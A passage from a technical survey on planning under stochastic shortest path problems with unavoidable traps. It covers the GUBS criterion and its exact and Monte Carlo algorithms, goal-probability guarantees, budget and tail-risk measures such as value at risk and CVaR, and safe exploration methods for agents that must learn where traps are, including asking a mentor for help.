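The long route is better once K exceeds about 2.04. If it cost 10 million instead of 10, its utility would be practically zero, but it would still be better for any K above 4.37. With a finite penalty D for failure, D would have to exceed 66 million to give the same choice. The utility in GUBS has a lower bound, so cost can lower the score only by a limited amount.

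The rate at which utility falls with cost therefore matters as much as K. At a rate of 0.1, costs of 100 and 10 million have nearly the same utility. At a rate of 0.01, the long route scores higher even without a bonus, 0.860 to 0.784, because costs of 2 and 10 now differ little in utility.

The exponential function also makes the agent willing to gamble on cost. A guaranteed cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37, while a coin toss between costs of 0 and 30 has an expected utility of 0.52, even though its average cost is higher, at 15. Freire and Delgado call this attitude risk-averse, but a later paper from the same group correctly calls it risk-prone.

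This may explain a weak result in their first experiment, which compared GUBS against two other criteria, a finite penalty and discounting. The river grid had 5 by 100 cells, and crossing by the bridge cost 201. When the current carried the swimmer downstream with probability 0.4 or 0.6, all three criteria gave similar trade-offs between goal probability and average cost. When that probability was 0.8, GUBS had a lower goal probability than the others for the same average cost. Lowering the rate of its exponential utility from 0.1 improved the results. At low rates the exponential is almost a straight line over the relevant costs, so maximising expected utility is closer to minimising average cost.

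### Why the best action depends on past spending

With a finite penalty, past costs don't affect what the agent should do next. In GUBS they do, because an extra unit of cost lowers the utility by less when the total is already high. With the exponential function and a rate of b, an agent that has spent C and is now in state s has the expected score

exp(−bC) × V(s) + K × P(s)

where P(s) is the policy's goal probability from s, and V(s) is the expected utility of the remaining cost, with failed runs counted as zero. As C grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't, so the agent becomes more cautious.

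Suppose K = 1 and the agent has to choose between the two routes. It takes the short route if it has spent nothing so far, and the long one if it has already spent more than 7.1.

In the retry example, the cost-dependent policies from the previous section achieved the lowest conditional cost by making six or seven safe tries before the risky one. Exponential GUBS never switches from safe tries to the risky one. At a rate of 0.1, the agent makes the risky try immediately if K is below about 1.02, and otherwise makes safe tries until one succeeds.

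To find the best policy, the planner again needs a copy of each state for every accumulated cost C. An action that costs c then has an immediate reward of u(C + c) − u(C), which is never positive. These rewards add up to the change in utility over the whole run. For example, costs of 3 and 4 give rewards of u(3) − u(0) and u(7) − u(3), which sum to u(7) − u(0). The agent also receives K when it reaches the goal.

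The enlarged problem has infinitely many states, because an agent in a trap can keep accumulating cost. Freire and Delgado solve it approximately for whole-number costs by working backwards from a maximum cost that the user chooses, similar to the budget B in the previous section.

### Exact algorithms for the exponential form

The exponential utility function makes an exact solution possible. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, proved that the best action stops depending on the accumulated cost once that cost passes a threshold. From then on, the agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility among those with the highest goal probability.

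The threshold comes from comparing this policy with every possible deviation. Suppose an action would raise the utility term V by ΔV but lower the goal probability by ΔP. After the agent has spent C, the deviation stops being worthwhile when exp(−bC) × ΔV ≤ K × ΔP, or

C ≥ (1/b) × ln( ΔV / (K × ΔP) )

The largest such value over all states and actions is a safe threshold. In the two-route example with K = 1, the short route raises the utility term by 0.306 and lowers the goal probability by 0.15, so the threshold is 10 × ln(0.306/0.15), or 7.1. Doubling K lowers the threshold by only 6.9 in any problem.

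Their algorithm, eGUBS-VI, has three steps:

1. Find the policy to follow beyond the threshold.
2. Compute the threshold.
3. Work backwards from the threshold to zero, choosing the best action for each state and each amount spent.

Freire and colleagues tested it on river grids 5 cells wide and 50 or 100 cells long, with K = 1 and a rate of 0.1. The traps were unavoidable because each step along the bank had a 1 percent chance of ending in the water.

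| Length of grid | Policy | Goal probability | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Safest | 0.921 | 47.8 |
| 50 | GUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| 100 | Safest | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | GUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer grid, giving up 0.2 percentage points of goal probability cut the average cost by about a third. This kind of trade motivated GUBS, although its inventors designed the river problem to show such a trade.

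The thresholds were 44 and 123, and the policy may need a separate table of actions for every amount spent up to the threshold. To save memory, Freire and colleagues also tried policies that could change only at a few amounts. They added these amounts one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised the score most, and the low amounts came first. With five amounts, the policy was already close to optimal.

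*GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Silva and Delgado, 2023) added a second exact algorithm, eGUBS-AO*, which uses heuristic search to avoid computing actions for irrelevant combinations of state and accumulated cost. A master's thesis, *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca* (Crispino, 2023), compares it with the simpler eGUBS-VI on river, navigation and Triangle Tireworld problems. eGUBS-AO* could do better when good heuristic estimates were available or the problem had very many states, while eGUBS-VI could be the better choice in other cases.

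The thesis also gives a lower threshold for problems with a known start state. If the agent has to spend at least 8 before it can choose between the two routes, it will always be past the threshold of 7.1 by then, so the planner can ignore past spending in that decision.

Both algorithms compute a complete policy before the agent acts. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado) presents UCT-GUBS, an approximate alternative for agents that have little time to plan. It simulates many runs from the current state, scores each one with GUBS, and selects the action with the highest average score. The agent takes that action and plans again. UCT-GUBS was faster than the exact algorithms on some of the test problems.

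### How much goal probability can a criterion give up?

A designer who uses the same settings for many problems may want a guarantee that limits how much goal probability the planner gives up to save cost. Crispino defines such a guarantee, called α-strong priority, for a number α between 0 and 1. A criterion has it if, in every problem and whatever the costs, it ranks one policy at least as high as another only when the first policy's goal probability is at least α times the second's. With α = 0.9, for example, only policies that succeed at least 90 percent of the time can rank as high as one that always succeeds.

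Exponential GUBS has this property because its utility stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a safer policy has goal probability P and a riskier one has Q. In the worst case for the safer policy, its successful runs cost so much that their utility is practically zero, and it scores P × K. In the best case for the riskier policy, its successful runs are free, and it scores Q × (1 + K). The riskier policy can therefore win only if

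Q / P ≥ K / (1 + K)

The designer guarantees α by setting K to at least α/(1 − α), which is 1 for α = 0.5, 9 for α = 0.9 and 99 for α = 0.99. With K = 9, for example, an agent is indifferent between a zero-cost attempt that succeeds 90 percent of the time and certain success at unlimited cost.

In the two-route example, the ratio of the goal probabilities is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Any K above 5.33 makes the long route preferable, whatever the two routes cost. With their actual costs, a K of 2.04 is enough.

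The next table combines Crispino's classification with one later criterion, α-MCMP:

| Criterion | α that it can guarantee in every problem |
|---|---|
| Highest goal probability, with or without cost as a tie-breaker | 1 |
| Finite penalty for failure | 0 |
| Discounted cost | 0 |
| GUBS | Any value, depending on u and K |
| α-MCMP | Any value, set directly |

Neither a finite penalty nor discounting guarantees that the agent will pursue the goal, because both assign failure a finite cost, and the only route to the goal may cost more. This is why the agent at the locked door gave up or waited forever when the key cost 20.

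Unlike the safety-first criteria, GUBS can select a policy with a tiny risk of failure if it greatly reduces cost. Crispino compares a policy that always succeeds at a cost of 1,000,001 with one that costs 1 and fails once in a million runs. At a rate of 0.4, GUBS selects the second policy unless K exceeds about 670,000.

According to Crispino and colleagues, α-MCMP is the other criterion that can guarantee any α. It changes the safety-first criterion MCMP by requiring a goal probability of α × P*(start) instead of P*(start). With α = 0.9, the two-route agent would need a goal probability of 0.855, so it would take the long route with probability 0.37 and the short one otherwise, at an expected cost of 4.93. GUBS with K = 9 has the same guarantee but takes the long route every time.

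Because the guarantee is based on probabilities of success, it can be weak when failures should be very rare. With α = 0.99, a planner could replace a policy that fails once in a million runs with one that fails about once in a hundred. For a reactor shutdown, the designer would need an α extremely close to 1, and therefore a very large K.

### Choosing the bonus for a required goal probability

Operators usually think in terms of an acceptable probability of failure, and Roche and colleagues object that K gives them only qualitative control over it. Raising K makes the policy more cautious, but operators can't read the goal probability directly from K. In the two-route example, raising K from 2.03 to 2.05 increases the goal probability from 0.80 to 0.95, while raising K from 3 to 3,000 changes nothing.

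The formula mentioned earlier, from the 2026 paper by Roche and colleagues on formal reachability guarantees, partly solves this problem by giving a bonus large enough to achieve a required goal probability.

The bound on the ratio of goal probabilities shows how a guarantee of this kind can work. Let p be the required goal probability, and set α = p/P*(start). If K is at least α/(1 − α), the best policy has a goal probability of at least α × P*(start) = p. For exponential GUBS, a sufficient bonus is therefore

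K = p / (P*(start) − p)

The planner has to compute P*(start) first. In the two-route example, where it is 0.95, the rule gives these results at a rate of 0.1:

| Required goal probability | Sufficient K | Route | Resulting goal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.11 | Short | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | Long | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 18 | Long | 0.95 |
| 0.94 | 94 | Long | 0.95 |

The requirement is met in every row, but the planner can be more cautious than necessary. When the required probability is 0.75, the short route would be safe enough and cost 2 instead of 10. The planner rejects it because the rule has to work for any costs, including a safe route with an enormous cost. If we know that every successful run costs between 2 and 10, we can replace the utility limits of 0 and 1 with 0.37 and 0.82. A bonus of 1.32 is then sufficient, and the planner takes the short route. As p approaches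 P*(start), the general rule requires an ever larger bonus, and at P*(start) no finite bonus is enough.

Roche and colleagues describe their method as a tractable approximation to minimising conditional cost under a failure limit. They tested it on Aircraft Routing and Exploding Blocks World against two planners that treat such limits as constraints. The first, i-dual, searches over expected visit counts and behaves like a safety-first planner when the penalty for traps is high. The second is a chance-constrained planner that assigns zero cost to giving up.

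Their method significantly reduced the expected cost compared with i-dual. We would expect this because their planner may accept some risk, while i-dual looks for the safest policy. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of allowing a trade-off than for this particular way of making it.

Exponential GUBS and the chance-constrained planner have different objectives. Roche and colleagues report that their method avoids the failure-seeking bias that can arise when giving up is free. In exponential GUBS, a failed run scores zero regardless of the cost accumulated before the trap, so failing early brings no advantage. In the earlier example, the safe policy always succeeds at a cost of 20, and the risky one succeeds 40 percent of the time at a cost of 25. At a rate of 0.1, GUBS gives the safe policy a score of 0.135 + K and the risky one 0.033 + 0.4K, so the safe policy scores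 higher for every K ≥ 0.

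## Cost budgets and measures of tail risk

Several risk measures score a policy by the probability distribution of its total cost. When a trap makes that cost infinite in some runs, some of these measures can still rank policies, while others give every policy an infinite score.

### Staying within a budget

Under one criterion, the agent has a fixed cost budget and chooses the policy most likely to reach the goal without exceeding it. Traps need no special treatment because a run that ends in one never reaches the goal, so it counts as a failure, just like a run that exceeds the budget.

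| Budget | Long route | Short route | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 5 | 0 | 0.80 | Short |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Long |
| Unlimited | 0.95 | 0.80 | Long |

Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, credit the criterion to a 1998 paper by Yu, Lin and Yan. Their example is a delivery truck with a strict deadline, where the cost is travel time. They note that the criterion doesn't need a proper policy and that, with an unlimited budget, it is the same as maximising goal probability.

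The paper's written definition requires only that the total cost stay within the budget. Taken literally, this means an agent that enters a zero-cost trap while within budget would succeed. The equation the paper solves avoids this by counting only runs that reach the goal.

### How the remaining budget enters the state

As with the delivery robot's battery, the planner has to work with pairs of a state s and a remaining budget b. The highest probability of success satisfies

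P(s, b) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P(s′, b − c(s, a))

where P is 1 at the goal if b is at least 0, and P is 0 everywhere if b is negative.

Consider the retry example again, in which a safe try costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1. A risky try costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a trap. Working upwards from small budgets gives:

| Remaining budget | Success if the next try is safe | Success if it is risky | Best next try |
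|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0.6 | Risky |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Risky |
| 6–10 | 0.64 | 0.6 | Safe |
| 11–15 | 0.676 | 0.6 | Safe |

With a budget of 50, the agent makes up to nine safe tries and then the risky one, and succeeds with probability 0.845. Here the agent should save its most dangerous action for last, whereas Hou and colleagues write that an agent can take more risks early in a run and should avoid them near the limit.

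Once the agent can no longer meet the budget, every action scores 0, so the criterion gives it no reason to avoid traps. Arriving slightly over budget also scores the same as never arriving. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) studies a softer rule for rewards, which penalises a run more the further it falls short of a threshold. The equivalent for costs would penalise a run in proportion to how far it exceeds the budget. But a trap would then have an infinite penalty again, so the budget criterion needs its hard cut-off to handle traps.

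### Algorithms for budgets

If every action has a positive cost, the planner can compute each value once, starting from the smallest budget. Zero-cost actions can create loops, but only among pairs of state and remaining budget that have the same remaining budget. Hou and colleagues group the pairs that can reach each other and run value iteration inside each group, starting with the groups that lead to no other group.

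They propose two main algorithms. TVI-DFS searches forward from the start and visits only the pairs the agent can reach with its given budget. TVI-DP works backwards from the goals and solves the problem for every budget up to a maximum, which helps if the budget may change during the run.

On random problems with 10,000 states, one goal and a budget equal to the lowest expected cost, value iteration took 478 seconds, TVI-DFS 18 and TVI-DP 10. With many goals, TVI-DFS was usually faster, because TVI-DP has to search back from each goal. Hou and colleagues conclude that both algorithms are faster than value iteration, but with the same choice of budget, TVI-DP was slower than value iteration in five of the eight competition domains they tested.

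These tests also provide little evidence about unavoidable traps. The budgets were multiples of the lowest expected cost, so that cost must have been finite. In the competition problems, every run that lasted until the final time step counted as reaching a goal.

Hou (2017) proves in *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion* that the problem becomes undecidable if costs can be negative, so no algorithm can solve every case. An agent could then repeat a loop to regain any amount of budget before heading for the goal.

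Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham show in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* how an agent that can't fully observe its state can learn from the costs it incurs. For example, the driver of an electric car can watch how fast the battery drains. This partially observable version is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as difficult as deciding whether a state described by yes-or-no variables is a trap.

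### Asking for the budget instead

We can also fix a probability t and find the smallest budget that a policy's cost exceeds with probability at most t. This budget is the policy's value at risk at level t. It is therefore at most 10 exactly when the policy's cost stays within 10 with probability at least 1 − t. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses this equivalence to turn minimising value at risk into a problem about probabilities.

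Value at risk at level t is finite as long as the probability of entering a trap is at most t. At t = 0.20, it is 2 for the short route and 10 for the long one, so the short route is better. At t = 0.10, it is infinite for the short route and 10 for the long one. At t = 0.03, it is infinite for both.

Value at risk stays finite because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are, which is also its main weakness. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives an example with t = 0.15. One action leads to the goal along a path of fixed length. The other reaches it almost immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes about twice as long as the first. The second action has the lower value at risk, and would even if the slow path were a million times longer.

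### Exponential utility

Exponential utility takes the whole distribution into account. In its risk-averse form, a policy with total cost C has the value

(1/λ) · ln E[exp(λC)]

where E is the expected value and the parameter λ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. The result is the fixed cost that the agent would consider equally bad. For λ close to zero, it is close to the expected cost. As λ grows, high costs have more influence.

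If a policy has any chance of ending in a trap with infinite cost, its value is infinite for every λ. In the two-route example, both routes have the same infinite value, as they do under expected cost.

The value can be infinite even without traps. At the jammed door, each push costs 1 and works half the time:

| λ | Value of pushing until the door opens |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 |
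| 0.5 | 3.09 |
| 0.6 | 3.88 |
| 0.69 | 8.35 |
| 0.7 | Infinite |

Each further push is half as likely to be needed, but it multiplies exp(λC) by exp(λ). If exp(λ) is 2 or more, the terms of the sum don't shrink, so the value is finite only for λ below ln 2 (about 0.693). In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) prove more generally that a loop with a cost of 1 and a repeat probability of p has a finite value only if λ is below −ln p.

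For the delivery robot, the criterion may therefore fail to distinguish a safe policy from a dangerous one. The harmless lift returns the robot to the dock with probability 0.9, and each round trip costs 2, so the lift has a finite value only if λ is below about 0.053. Above that, the lift and the stairs both have infinite value, although only the stairs can topple the robot.

Exponential utility is convenient to compute when the value is finite. The cost so far multiplies the score of every option by the same factor, so the best action depends only on the current state. GUBS loses this property because it adds a bonus for reaching the goal. Other utility functions also require more than the current state, and Bäuerle and Rieder handle them with an extended state space in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*.

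Patek (2001), in *On terminating Markov decision processes with a risk-averse objective function*, characterised the optimal policy for stochastic shortest path problems and studied when value and policy iteration converge. Su and colleagues allow both costs and rewards in a problem, but they require every policy to finish with probability 1, which rules out traps. They show that some stationary policy is then optimal whenever the best value is finite, and that value iteration or a linear program can find it.

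For a risk-averse agent, discounting no longer has the same effect as a random end to the run. A cost of 0.2 per step with a discount factor of 0.9 always adds up to 2. If each step instead has a 10 percent chance of ending the run, the total averages 2 but varies, so the agent considers it worse.

λ is hard to choose because it has no intuitive unit, so Su and colleagues prefer a related measure, entropic value at risk. The user chooses a level, such as the worst tenth of outcomes, and λ is set to the value that gives the lowest bound. For the jammed door, the result is about 7.6, with λ near 0.55. If all policies finish with probability 1, the measure is finite at every level above zero, because a small enough λ always gives a finite bound. A trap with infinite cost still makes it infinite.

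In the test problem, a gambler wins each bet with probability 0.68 and can quit at any time, but must stop on reaching 7 units of money or going broke. Going broke is a kind of trap with a finite penalty, a reward of −1. At level 0.2, the best policy is to quit immediately. At level 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets and finishes with either 7 units or nothing.

### The risk-seeking form stays finite

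Reversing the sign in the exponent gives a risk-seeking criterion that maximises E[exp(−λC)], which is exponential GUBS without its bonus for reaching the goal. A run that ends in a trap contributes 0, so every policy has a score between 0 and 1.

If the cost of reaching the goal is fixed, as in the two-route example, we can convert the score back into a cost:

- Long: 10 + ln(1/0.95)/λ = 10 + 0.051/λ
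- Short: 2 + ln(1/0.80)/λ = 2 + 0.223/λ

The criterion therefore adds a finite penalty for the risk of failure. The long route is better if λ is below about 0.021, and the short route is better above that. As λ approaches zero, the penalty outweighs any difference in cost, so the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal is best.

When every action costs 1, the criterion ranks policies in the same order as discounting with a factor of exp(−λ), so the delivery robot takes the harmless lift only if λ is below about 0.00006.

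### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction t of outcomes. To compute it for the worst tenth, we take the highest-cost outcomes until their probabilities add up to 0.1, counting only part of the last one's probability if necessary, and average their costs. With t = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and as t approaches 0, it approaches the worst-case cost.

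The worst fraction always includes the runs that end in a trap. If the trap has infinite cost, CVaR is therefore infinite as soon as the agent has any chance of entering it. A finite penalty D solves this. Suppose a run in the two-route example ends with a penalty of 30 when the agent enters the trap, so a failed run costs 40 by the long route and 32 by the short one:

| Fraction t | Long route | Short route | Lower CVaR |
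|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 8 | Short |
| 0.5 | 13 | 14 | Long |
| 0.2 | 17.5 | 32 | Long |
| 0.1 | 25 | 32 | Long |
| 0.05 | 40 | 32 | Short |
| 0.01 | 40 | 32 | Short |

The worst tenth of short trips consists entirely of failures, while the worst tenth of long trips is half failures and half successes that cost 10. The long route therefore has the lower CVaR, although the short one has the lower expected cost. At this level, the long route is better under CVaR when the penalty exceeds 16, but under expected cost only when it exceeds 53.3.

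The last two rows are more surprising because an extremely cautious agent returns to the route that fails four times as often. On both routes, the worst twentieth of outcomes contains only failures, so comparing the routes by CVaR means comparing the cost of a failed long trip with that of a failed short trip, regardless of how often each occurs. Raising D doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both. If the agent could also give up at the start at a cost of 30, it would do so in these two rows.

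### Computing the best policy for CVaR

Meggendorfer developed two exact algorithms for CVaR in stochastic shortest path problems. Both require that some policy is proper from every state and that every action outside the goal has a positive whole-number cost. They therefore don't apply to problems with traps unless the modeller adds something like a give-up action.

Both algorithms rely on the same observation. If every action costs 1 and a policy's value at risk is n, then

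CVaR = n + (1/t) · (expected cost still to come after n)

where runs that have already reached the goal count as zero. For the worst tenth at the jammed door, n is 4. The door is still closed after four pushes with probability 1/16, and it then needs two more on average, so CVaR is 4 + 10 × 2/16 = 5.25. Once a run has cost more than n, the agent can simply minimise expected cost. Before that, it has to weigh reaching the goal within n against ending up somewhere with a high remaining cost.

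The first algorithm solves a linear program for each possible n in turn, and can stop when n exceeds the lowest CVaR found so far. The second uses a form of value iteration that stores, for each state, a set of trade-offs between the probability of reaching the goal within n and the expected cost afterwards. It can handle several values of t at once. Both algorithms need exponential time in the worst case, and the best policy may need exponential memory because it depends on the cost so far.

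Meggendorfer tested them with t = 0.1 on a robot that has to get past a wandering janitor, and on models of two communication protocols:

| Problem | States | Expected cost | CVaR | Linear programs | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Robot, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | Over an hour | 221 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | Out of memory | 3 s |
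| Wireless network | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | Out of memory | 1 s |

Meggendorfer describes the running time of value iteration as comparable to that of minimising expected cost. This is true for the protocols, but on the largest robot problem value iteration took 221 seconds, while minimising expected cost took 15.

Applying CVaR separately at every step would make dynamic programming much simpler, but Su and colleagues show that this nested version can be infinite even without traps. At the jammed door, the worst tenth of outcomes after each push consists only of failures, so the equation becomes V = 1 + V, the same as for a trap. Their result contradicts a theorem that Ahmadi and colleagues published in 2021.

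More recent methods still need finite averages. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total to the state because, in general, no rule based on the state alone is optimal for CVaR. Its guarantees require the average returns to stay bounded during the computation. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) applies CVaR to planetary rovers that don't know in advance how costly each path will be. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it to single-step costs under partial observation, and its definition assumes a finite average.

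### Disliking variable costs is not the same as disliking traps

The harmless lift never fails, but its cost varies a lot, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 19. An agent that only wants to avoid traps takes it anyway, but one that only dislikes variability would rather fail every time at a known cost. In the two-route example with D = 30, giving up at the start always costs 30, so its variance is zero. If we add half the variance to the expected cost, giving up scores 30, the long route 32.9 and the short route 80. An agent that minimizes this score gives up at the start, even though the long route succeeds 95 percent of the time.

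Baier and colleagues also explain that when an agent collects rewards under a variance penalty, it must minimise its further earnings once it has earned a lot. More reward would move its total further from the average, and the variance grows with the square of that distance. Counting only outcomes below the average doesn't always prevent this, but replacing the variance with the average absolute distance from the average does if the penalty's weight is at most one half.

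These alternatives still place no value on reaching the goal itself. Baier and colleagues merge all states from which no further reward is available into a single final state, so a trap and a goal can become the same state, as free traps and goals did under minimum cost.

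## Traps the planner does not know about

So far the planner has known the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them by acting may be unable to avoid a trap that a planner that knows them could avoid, because the agent doesn't know where the trap is.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors that look the same. One leads to the goal, and the other to a shaft it can't climb out of. In one possible world the left door is safe, and in the other the right door is. P*(start) is 1 in both worlds, because a planner that knows which world it is in picks the safe door, so the trap is avoidable by the definition used so far.

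The robot doesn't know which world it is in. Whatever learning rule it follows, the rule picks the left door with some probability p.

| World | Probability of this world | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left door is safe | 1/2 | 1 − p |
| Right door is safe | 1/2 | p |

The overall probability of failure is ½ · (1 − p) + ½ · p = ½. Since p cancels out, every rule fails half the time. No rule is safe in both worlds, because p would have to be both 1 and 0. The robot can find out which door was safe only by going through one. If it had reason to give the first world a probability of 0.9, the best rule would pick the left door and fail with probability 0.1.

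We can therefore define avoidability relative to what an agent knows. Traps are avoidable if a single rule reaches the goal with probability 1 in every world the agent considers possible. It isn't enough for each world to have its own safe policy.

This old example appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where an agent's first output sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) states the result in terms of regret, the difference between what the best policy for the true world would earn and what the learner earns. Every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds, so its average regret per step in that world never shrinks to zero.

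Kosoy adds that many algorithms with good regret guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions. Suppose a learner in some state has two actions, one safe and one fatal. It already prefers the safe action but picks between the two at random in 1 percent of its steps. It then has a 0.5 percent chance of entering the trap on each visit to that state, and a 99.3 percent chance over 1,000 visits.

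### What would make the choice safe

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, sort the assumptions that researchers use to escape this problem into three groups: the agent can recover from every error, it has prior knowledge, or it can get help. In the two-door problem, any of these would be enough:

| What we add | What the robot does | Probability of failure |
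|---|---|---|
| A ladder in the shaft | Tries one door, then the other if necessary | 0 |
| A third door that the robot knows is safe | Uses the third door | 0 |
| A sensor that identifies the shaft correctly 90 percent of the time | Follows the sensor | 0.1 |
| A record of one earlier run | Copies a success, or picks the other door after a failure | 0 |
| A helper who knows the doors | Asks once | 0 |

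The ladder makes the problem safe by removing the trap. Much of the theory of learning in stochastic shortest path problems makes a similar assumption. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm for general problems of this type whose average excess cost per run shrinks to zero. If a policy takes too long, the algorithm switches to one that heads for the goal as quickly as possible. The main guarantee requires that the agent can reach the goal from every state in a finite expected number of steps. Without this requirement, a single wrong door would make the excess cost infinite, because a run ends only at the goal. A variant of the algorithm allows traps, but the agent must be able to reset when it gets stuck.

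Another way to get a guarantee is to compare the learner only with the best result still possible after its earlier mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in hell then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

The third door is safe, but the robot learns nothing about the other two by using it. If the third door costs 20 and the safe door among the other two costs 2, the robot incurs a cost of 20 every time. To do better, it needs another source of information.

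A warning lowers the risk without removing it. If the robot takes three independent sensor readings and follows the majority, it fails with probability 0.028. More readings lower this probability, but never to zero, so the trap remains unavoidable in the strict sense.

One earlier run is enough only because each door always leads to the same place. When outcomes involve chance, records can show that a transition is possible but not that it is impossible. A robot that falls on 1 percent of its climbs up a staircase still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 climbs in a row without falling (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The graph test for avoidable traps requires knowing exactly which transitions are possible, so data alone can support the claim that a risk is small, but not the claim that a policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

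### Exploring with a way back

An agent can also limit its exploration to states from which it can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) formalized this in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. The agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible world, and the user chooses a safety level δ. If someone recalls the agent at a random time, it must have a policy that returns it to its home state with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief.

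The agent has to use the same return policy in all worlds, for the same reason as with the two doors. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example of a place from which one of two routes certainly leads back, but the agent doesn't know which. They consider it unsafe to go there.

They also show that the planner can't average the possible worlds into a single model. Suppose the only way back is through a gate that either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the gate half the time, like the jammed door in the first section, so an agent that keeps pushing appears certain to get back, when the true probability is one half.

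Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It plans with the average model but subtracts a correction at every step, which is larger the less certain the agent is about the transition. For a gate that the agent believes will open with probability 0.9, the correction is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per push. The lower bound v on the probability of getting back then satisfies

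v = 0.9 + 0.1v − 0.18

so v = 0.8. The true probability is 0.9, so the method doubles the probability of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel observed the same factor of two in a grid experiment.

In their largest experiment, a simulated rover explored an area of Mars measuring 2 by 1 kilometres for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, which made some craters into traps. It could measure the terrain from a distance, so it had some warning. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell, measured as a reduction in entropy:

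| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model with a safety level of 0.98 did just as badly. The cautious rovers took longer to plan, about 6 seconds per step at a safety level of 0.98 compared with 1.6 seconds for the rover without the requirement.

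This method is meant to be safe during learning, but its guarantee is weaker over a whole mission than for a single plan. The rover replans after every step and applies the same safety level each time, so the risks can add up, as they do when an agent starts each stage with a fresh failure limit.

Later methods rely more on similarities between states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of states that the agent knows are safe and expands it cautiously, but requires deterministic transitions. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, use analogies between states so that the agent can explore safely when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. For example, an agent that knows one icy bridge is dangerous can infer that another is too, without slipping on it. These methods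 are only as safe as the similarities they assume. If an agent treats the two doors as analogous, what it learns about either one will mislead it about the other.

### Asking for help

An advisor can replace some of this prior knowledge. In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent acts on its own only when it is confident that an action is safe, and otherwise lets the advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. If the planning horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on the agent's total loss grows 1,000-fold and the number of requests for help grows about 10-fold. The proof covers a finite number of possible worlds, each with a finite number of states.

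Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and applies what it has learned when a situation resembles one it has seen before. Over time, its average loss compared with the mentor approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The agent needs no resets or prior knowledge of the environment.

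This may take an impractically long time. The bound on the average loss falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension of the state space. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten. The guarantees in both papers cover only expected performance, so the agent could still enter a trap.

### Methods that are safe only after training

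Many reinforcement learning methods discover traps by entering them. This is acceptable in a simulator, where the learner can start again, but a physical robot may have only one attempt.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the lowest total cost after taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the cost just incurred plus the lowest estimate in the next state. In a trap, these estimates can grow without limit, as they do in value iteration. Capping them at the penalty D prevents this growth without the drawbacks of discounting.

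Pereira and de Barros propose two algorithms for learning with traps, Finite-Penalty Q-learning and Dual Dyna-Q. Dual Dyna-Q is model-based, meaning that it also estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. In simulated grid navigation and planning problems, the algorithms reliably reached the goal at low cost and significantly outperformed both discounted learners and standard model-free learners.

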